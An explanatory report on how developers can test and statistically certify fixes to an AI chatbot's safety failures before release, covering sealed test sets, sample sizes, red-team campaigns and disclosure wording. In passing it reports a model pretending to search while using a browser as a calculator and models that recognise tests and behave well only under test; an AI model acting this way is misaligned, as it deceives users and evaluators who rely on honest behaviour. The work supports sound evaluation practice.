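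In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on testing before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) on behalf of businesses including device makers and model developers. The Chamber supports grading devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, but warns that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. This warning is about the framework as a whole and leaves open how much testing each change should need. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA also plans to finalise its broader draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifetime.

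The objection is strongest for safety fixes, because users remain exposed to a known failure while the developer tests the repair. A plan approved in advance removes the wait for a regulator, but the developer still needs time to test the repair. For the chatbot, running 400 prompts is quick. Collecting 400 new prompts and grading the replies takes longer, but the developer can collect the prompts before it knows which failures it will have to fix.

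## How should a pre-release protocol handle a fix made after the test?

A developer with unused prompts in reserve can fix the chatbot after a failed test and still publish a valid failure rate for the version it releases. The developer has to decide what counts as a pass before seeing any results, and test each new candidate on prompts that played no part in making it.

The following protocol is a synthesis, not an official standard. Institutes and research teams have published support for many of its steps, but the combination, the five-round limit and most of the arithmetic come from applying the statistics of repeated testing to this case.

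1. Write down the claim, the limit, the pass mark and the maximum number of rounds.
2. Have someone outside the training team collect and seal one test set for each round.
3. Freeze the release candidate, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before every conversation), its filters and the grading method.
4. Score the candidate once. If it passes, release exactly that version.
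5. If it fails, open the set, study the failures and fix the model.
6. Move the opened items to the regression test, and score the new candidate on the next sealed set.
7. Publish the result of every round, including the failed ones.

If the fifth candidate also fails, the developer hasn't established its claim. If it then gave itself five more rounds with a new error allowance, it would regain the advantage of repeated attempts, which gave a chatbot at the limit a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

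### Settling the claim first

For the chatbot, the claim could be that the released version gives unacceptable replies to fewer than 5% of the prompts that contractors write under a given set of instructions. The developer also needs a limit on refusals of harmless requests, because a chatbot that refuses everything would easily meet the first limit. If a candidate must meet both limits, each test can use the full error allowance, because a candidate that breaks either limit must still pass the test for that limit to be released.

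NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, gives similar advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, asks evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they develop or run a test, and to acknowledge what they leave out. The document mainly covers automated tests of capabilities and excludes red-teaming and tests of how models tend to behave, so applying its advice to a safety failure rate goes beyond its stated scope.

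The claim should also specify the number of replies per prompt. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 held-out prompts, or 1,640 in all, and reported that 4 prompts drew a harmful reply, but not how many replies were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful reply, but not the share of replies that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* found that many prompts fail only on some runs, so the two shares can differ widely. One reply per prompt is enough to estimate how often a single request goes wrong, but a claim about users who keep trying needs several.

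Finally, the developer should set the number of test items in advance. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to certify agents trained by reinforcement learning, suggests saving effort by adding test runs only when early results look promising. This raises the risk of wrongly passing a model unless the tester corrects for it. Suppose a tester wants to show a failure rate below 1% and accepts a model that has no failures on 299 items. If the model fails once, the tester extends the test to 473 items and accepts the model if it has no more failures. Accepting only models with no failures in 299 items, or only those with at most one in 473, has a 5% risk of passing a model that fails exactly 1% of the time. Using the two rules together raises that risk to 7.6%.

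*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage AI agents do in simulated business software, avoided this problem. Its protocol specified in advance 32 runs of one important task for two of the models, rather than leaving runs to be added later if the interval looked too wide.

### How many items each round needs

A model with failure rate $p$ gets through $n$ independent items without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To keep the risk of wrongly passing a model at the limit down to $\alpha$, the developer needs

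$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a limit of 1% and a risk of 5%, this gives 298.1, so the test needs 299 items. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Kaur reports the same two numbers.

A rule that tolerates one failure has to count the ways in which exactly one item can fail:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} \le \alpha$$

At a limit of 1%, the smallest number of items that satisfies this is 473.

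With five rounds, the developer can divide the 5% allowance into 1% per round. The chance that any candidate over the limit passes is then at most 5%, however the developer arrives at its fixes. With $\alpha$ set to 1%, a clean pass requires 459 items instead of 299, or 4,603 instead of 2,995 if the limit is 0.1%.

A stricter test also rejects more good models. The table shows how often a model would pass if its true failure rate were 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% limit.

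| Failures allowed | Items for a single test | Chance that the good model passes | Items per round, with five rounds | Chance that the good model passes a given round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% | 459 | 40% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% | 662 | 62% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% | 838 | 76% |

Requiring zero failures uses the fewest items per round, but it rejects a good model more than half the time when the developer allows five rounds. If items are easy to collect, it's better to use more of them and accept one or two failures.

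The chatbot is far from meeting a 1% limit. If its true failure rate were 3%, it would get through 299 prompts without a failure in about one test in 9,000. With a limit of 5%, 400 prompts per round and a 1% risk, the chatbot can fail at most 10 times and still pass, so its 12 failures would fail the test. A version with a true rate of 3% would pass 34% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% would pass 82% of the time. The developer should therefore aim for a rate well below the limit before using up a sealed set.

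These numbers apply when each prompt is an independent draw. If prompts come in families of similar wordings, with $m$ prompts per family and a correlation of $\rho$ between results within a family, a common correction divides the number of prompts by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Kaur uses families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 as an example, which gives a divisor of 1.9. The 459 prompts then carry about as much information as 242 independent ones, and the developer would need roughly 870 to match 459 independent ones. Kaur considers this approximation good enough for planning but recommends calculating the published interval with a model that represents the families directly.

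Grader errors also affect the bound on the failure rate. If the grader misses a quarter of real failures, a test of 299 items with no recorded failures supports a true rate below 1.33%, not 1%. Supporting a 1% bound with that grader takes 398 items with no recorded failures.

### Sealing the items and freezing the model

The developer should collect all the prompts for the five sets at once, remove near-copies of training prompts, and divide the rest at random. If it wrote a new set after each failure, later sets might be easier or might focus on the weakness the team had just fixed.

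Someone outside the training team should hold the test sets. Kaur recommends independent bodies with controlled access. NIST (2026) launched its blind-testing programme in July with three tests and results from a single model. The programme will publish measures of uncertainty with the scores, but it isn't specifically for safety tests. Until such services grow, most developers will probably have to use a separate internal team, which is a weaker safeguard because both teams answer to the same managers.

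Researchers who use AI to repair software have adopted a similar separation. *P2Patch* (2026) describes agents that use working attacks to help fix security flaws. People outside the repair process write the final tests before scoring begins and never show them to the agents. Only the finished patch goes to the final tests. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) looks for information lost when software moves a conversation between AI services. AI agents wrote its main test sets from a specification, without access to the code under test. The paper says that a set used to devise a repair "cannot independently evaluate that repair", and that only blind sets written afterwards can. Sets that the developer seals in advance can also evaluate it independently, as long as nobody on the repair team has seen them.

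The candidate should stay unchanged from the start of the test until release. A new system prompt or a looser filter can change the failure rate without any retraining. The grading method should also stay fixed. NAAIMES recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders whenever evaluators compare versions.

If the team has several possible fixes, it should use its own development data to choose one, and submit only that one. *EvalRx* (2026), a system that diagnoses and repairs weaknesses in AI models, selects repairs this way and saves the unseen cases for a final check. Its designers would have preferred a separate set for making this choice but had too few samples.

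### Scoring once and opening a failed set

Test software often repeats a run when something goes wrong, which makes it harder to score a candidate only once. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, an audit found that the software restarted a run up to five times after an error and kept only the last attempt. The researchers turned the feature off. Such restarts give a model extra chances to pass if its own behaviour can cause the errors. The developer should list in advance the technical faults that justify a repeat, such as a server outage, and log every repeat.

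The same study, which held out models rather than prompts, had a strict rule for mistakes in the test itself. If the researchers had to repair the test software after running it on a held-out model, that model no longer counted as held out, and they had to start again with another. The chatbot developer would likewise move to the next sealed set of prompts. This may use up several sealed sets, but without the rule a team could keep correcting the grader until the result improved.

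After a failed round, the developer can read everything in the opened set and so can no longer use it to judge a new candidate. The opened items still belong in the regression test, where they show whether later changes undo the fix. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) cites a self-improving system that was better at predicting what its changes would repair than what they would break. Many of the new failures were unexpected, which is a reason to test the next candidate on a full random set and not only on prompts near the repair.

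Any sets that remain after a pass can stay sealed for the next release.

### When experts can write only a few items

Five clean rounds at a limit of 1% could use up 2,295 prompts. That is affordable when contractors write ordinary harmful requests, but it may not be when biologists write realistic questions about dangerous pathogens.

The developer would need far fewer prompts if it agreed not to read them. Under the pass-or-fail approach of Feng and colleagues, an outside custodian could use the same 459 prompts in all five rounds, and the team would look for failures with other prompts that don't need an expert.

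The drawback is that the custodian may see the chatbot give working instructions for a weapon and be unable to tell the team which prompt produced them. A sensible rule would let the custodian reveal the prompt when a failure exceeds a stated severity, and would then require the developer to replace the test set.

A developer with even fewer items should claim less. If it has 100 expert-written prompts per round and accepts a 1% risk, a round with no failures supports an upper limit of 4.5% on the failure rate.

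### Fresh items from real conversations

Companies with many users have a large supply of new test items. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's method of replaying ChatGPT conversations with a new model. They forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour by grading the model's replies to a random sample of recent conversations. After the release, they checked the forecasts by grading real conversations with the same fixed method.

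The study also tested how well prompts that had made earlier models misbehave predict behaviour in use. For kinds of disallowed content whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, these prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly in 7 of 13 cases, about as good as guessing, while the replayed conversations did so in 12 of 13. This supports keeping such prompts in the regression test but excluding them from the published rate.

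The replayed conversations predicted exact rates less well. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real figure, but one was far off. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product. Overall, the method did not beat the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, partly because many rates hardly changed.

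These items are also an imperfect random sample. OpenAI left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't agreed to let it use their data. Serious failures are rare in ordinary traffic, and a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. The developer would have to pick out requests for dangerous help, sample from those, and set the sample aside before the training team could use it.

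Real conversations help with models that recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on this measure and two others. If the chatbot developer has to use written prompts, it should publish how often the model seemed to recognise them as tests, because adding more prompts of the same kind won't expose a model that behaves well only in tests.

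Outsiders can do something similar with public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on these conversations were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

### Test writers with the same blind spots

A sealed set split off at random will resemble the rest of the collection, including its gaps. If none of the contractors thought of hiding a request in computer code, no sealed set will contain a request hidden that way. The vision model that Qi and Wang repaired did well on new questions from the generator that produced its training data, but failed badly on photos from elsewhere.

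The developer can reserve some writers or automated attackers for testing and never train on their work, as OpenAI did with its held-out attacker. The report needs a separate line for the results from these sources. Kaur's suggested reporting template likewise includes the success rate of attack types that the developer held out. But splitting a set weakens each claim. A clean result on half of the 459 prompts supports a limit of 2% for that half.

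A reserved writer can also become less useful once the developer opens a failed set from that writer and trains on similar prompts, because the writer's next set will contain new prompts in a familiar style. A developer that expects several rounds of testing needs a different writer for each round, or a custodian who reports only pass or fail on the reserved writers' sets.

### Tests that are not random samples

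Much safety testing consists of experts or automated systems searching for a way past the safeguards. They choose each prompt in response to the last reply, so the formulas for independent prompts don't apply. Kaur recommends counting the whole campaign as one trial, even if the attacker sends a hundred prompts. A second trial requires another attacker to start from the beginning without access to the first one's notes.

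On that basis, the developer can follow the same protocol with fresh attackers in place of fresh prompts. If 29 independent campaigns all fail, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of such campaigns would succeed. With five rounds, it needs 44 campaigns per round. Few developers could afford this many with human experts, but automated attackers make it more realistic.

An attack that never works provides no evidence that a model is safe, so testers should first try the method on a model they know to be unsafe. They also need to know how often it succeeds against a safe one. Kaur gives an example of a method that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the method instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failed campaign multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

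Other tests are fixed collections of difficult questions. A low failure rate on such a collection doesn't limit the failure rate in real use unless the developer can show how the two rates are related. Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the prompts might still be close to what attackers send. The developer can still use such a collection in a sealed test, but has to name the collection in the claim.

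### Cheaper options and urgent fixes

A team that finds a dangerous failure the day before a release, or in a model that people already use, may not have time for another round of testing. Preparing the sealed test sets in advance removes most of the delay. If there still isn't time, the developer can do less testing and make a weaker claim about the fixed model.

| Option | What it supports | What remains unknown |
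|---|---|---|
| Release the tested model with a filter that blocks bad replies | The old upper limit | How many failures the filter catches, and how many harmless requests it blocks |
| Run the old and new models on the same fresh items | A claim that the new model is better, or not much worse | The failure rate in use, if the items aren't a random sample |
| Publish the old result as the old model's | A record of what the developer tested | The failure rate of the released model |

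The filter is usually the best emergency measure. If it can only replace a reply with a fixed refusal, it can't turn an acceptable reply into a dangerous one. The chatbot's upper limit of 5.2% therefore still applies to each prompt, although a user who gets a refusal may rephrase the request and try again. This reasoning fails if the filter rewrites replies or sends the user to another model. To claim a lower rate, the developer has to test the model and filter together on fresh prompts, because it probably designed the filter around the 12 known failures.

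Comparing two versions on the same items removes much of the chance variation, since both face the same easy and hard prompts. With $b$ for the number of items that only the old model fails and $c$ for the number that only the new one fails, the reduction in the failure rate and its standard error are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the old chatbot fails 12 of 400 fresh prompts and the new one fails 5, including 3 that the old one also fails. Then 9 prompts fail only on the old model ($b$) and 2 fail only on the new one ($c$), so the reduction is 1.75 percentage points with a standard error of 0.82. If the same counts came from two separate sets of 400 prompts, the standard error would be 1.02. If the fix had made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance of the new model doing better on at least 9 of the 11 prompts where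 the two differ, so this is fairly good evidence of an improvement.

Testing both versions on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed by more when the versions mostly fail on the same ones. If two chatbots each have a 3% failure rate and share three quarters of their failures, the non-inferiority test needs about 930 prompts given to both, instead of a separate set of 3,600 for each.

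However, a comparison doesn't always take fewer prompts than a test against a fixed limit. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per model when each model is tested on a separate set, whereas as few as 299 can be enough to show that one model's rate is below 1%. Comparisons are most useful for collections of difficult cases, where the failure rate itself means little. Neither model's failures should have influenced the choice of test items.

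If the dangerous model is already in use and no filter works, the developer may reasonably release the fix before testing it. It should disclose that the fix is untested, set a deadline for the sealed test and prepare to withdraw the new version if it fails. The decision depends on how bad the known failure is compared with what the fix might break. Waiting a week is hard to justify when a flaw gives attackers access to users' email, but the developer can usually wait for another round of testing when a chatbot sometimes gives poor medical advice.

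### What to publish

Kaur reviewed nine public reports on leading models and found only one rate of harmful behaviour reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. Publishing both numbers for every round takes almost no effort and shows readers how many attempts the developer needed.

The report should also describe anything that went wrong with the plan. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts before the release of GPT-5.4, then replaced them with improved ones after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They later found two errors in the comparison figures. They report the results at all three stages and warn readers not to treat the final version of one favourable result as confirmation.

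For the chatbot, suppose that the developer fixes the model after the 12 failures and that the new version fails on 4 of the next 400 prompts. The disclosure could read:

> The released chatbot is version B. Before testing, the company set a limit of 5% for unacceptable replies to English prompts that its contractors wrote to request dangerous help. It allowed up to five rounds of 400 unseen prompts, with one reply per prompt. A version passed if it failed on no more than 10 prompts. In round 1, version A failed on 12 prompts (3.0%, 95% interval 1.7% to 5.2%) and did not pass. The company then produced version B by training version A further on those failures and similar prompts, so the round 1 interval does not apply to version B. In round 2, version B failed on 4 new prompts (1.0%) and passed. Its failure rate on prompts of this kind is below 2.9%, at a confidence level of 95% after allowing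 for all five rounds. The company released version B without further changes. It did not test other languages or long conversations.

The 2.9% is a 99% upper limit for round 2 alone. Using a 99% limit in each of the five rounds keeps the overall confidence at 95% or more, whichever round is the last.

A developer that skipped the second test could publish something shorter:

> Version A failed on 12 of 400 unseen prompts (3.0%, 95% interval 1.7% to 5.2%). The company then trained it on those failures and released the result as version B. The company has not tested version B on new prompts and does not know version B's failure rate.

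If the company had kept the other 388 prompts out of the fix and version B had passed all of them, the company could replace the last clause with a cautious upper limit of 6.1%.
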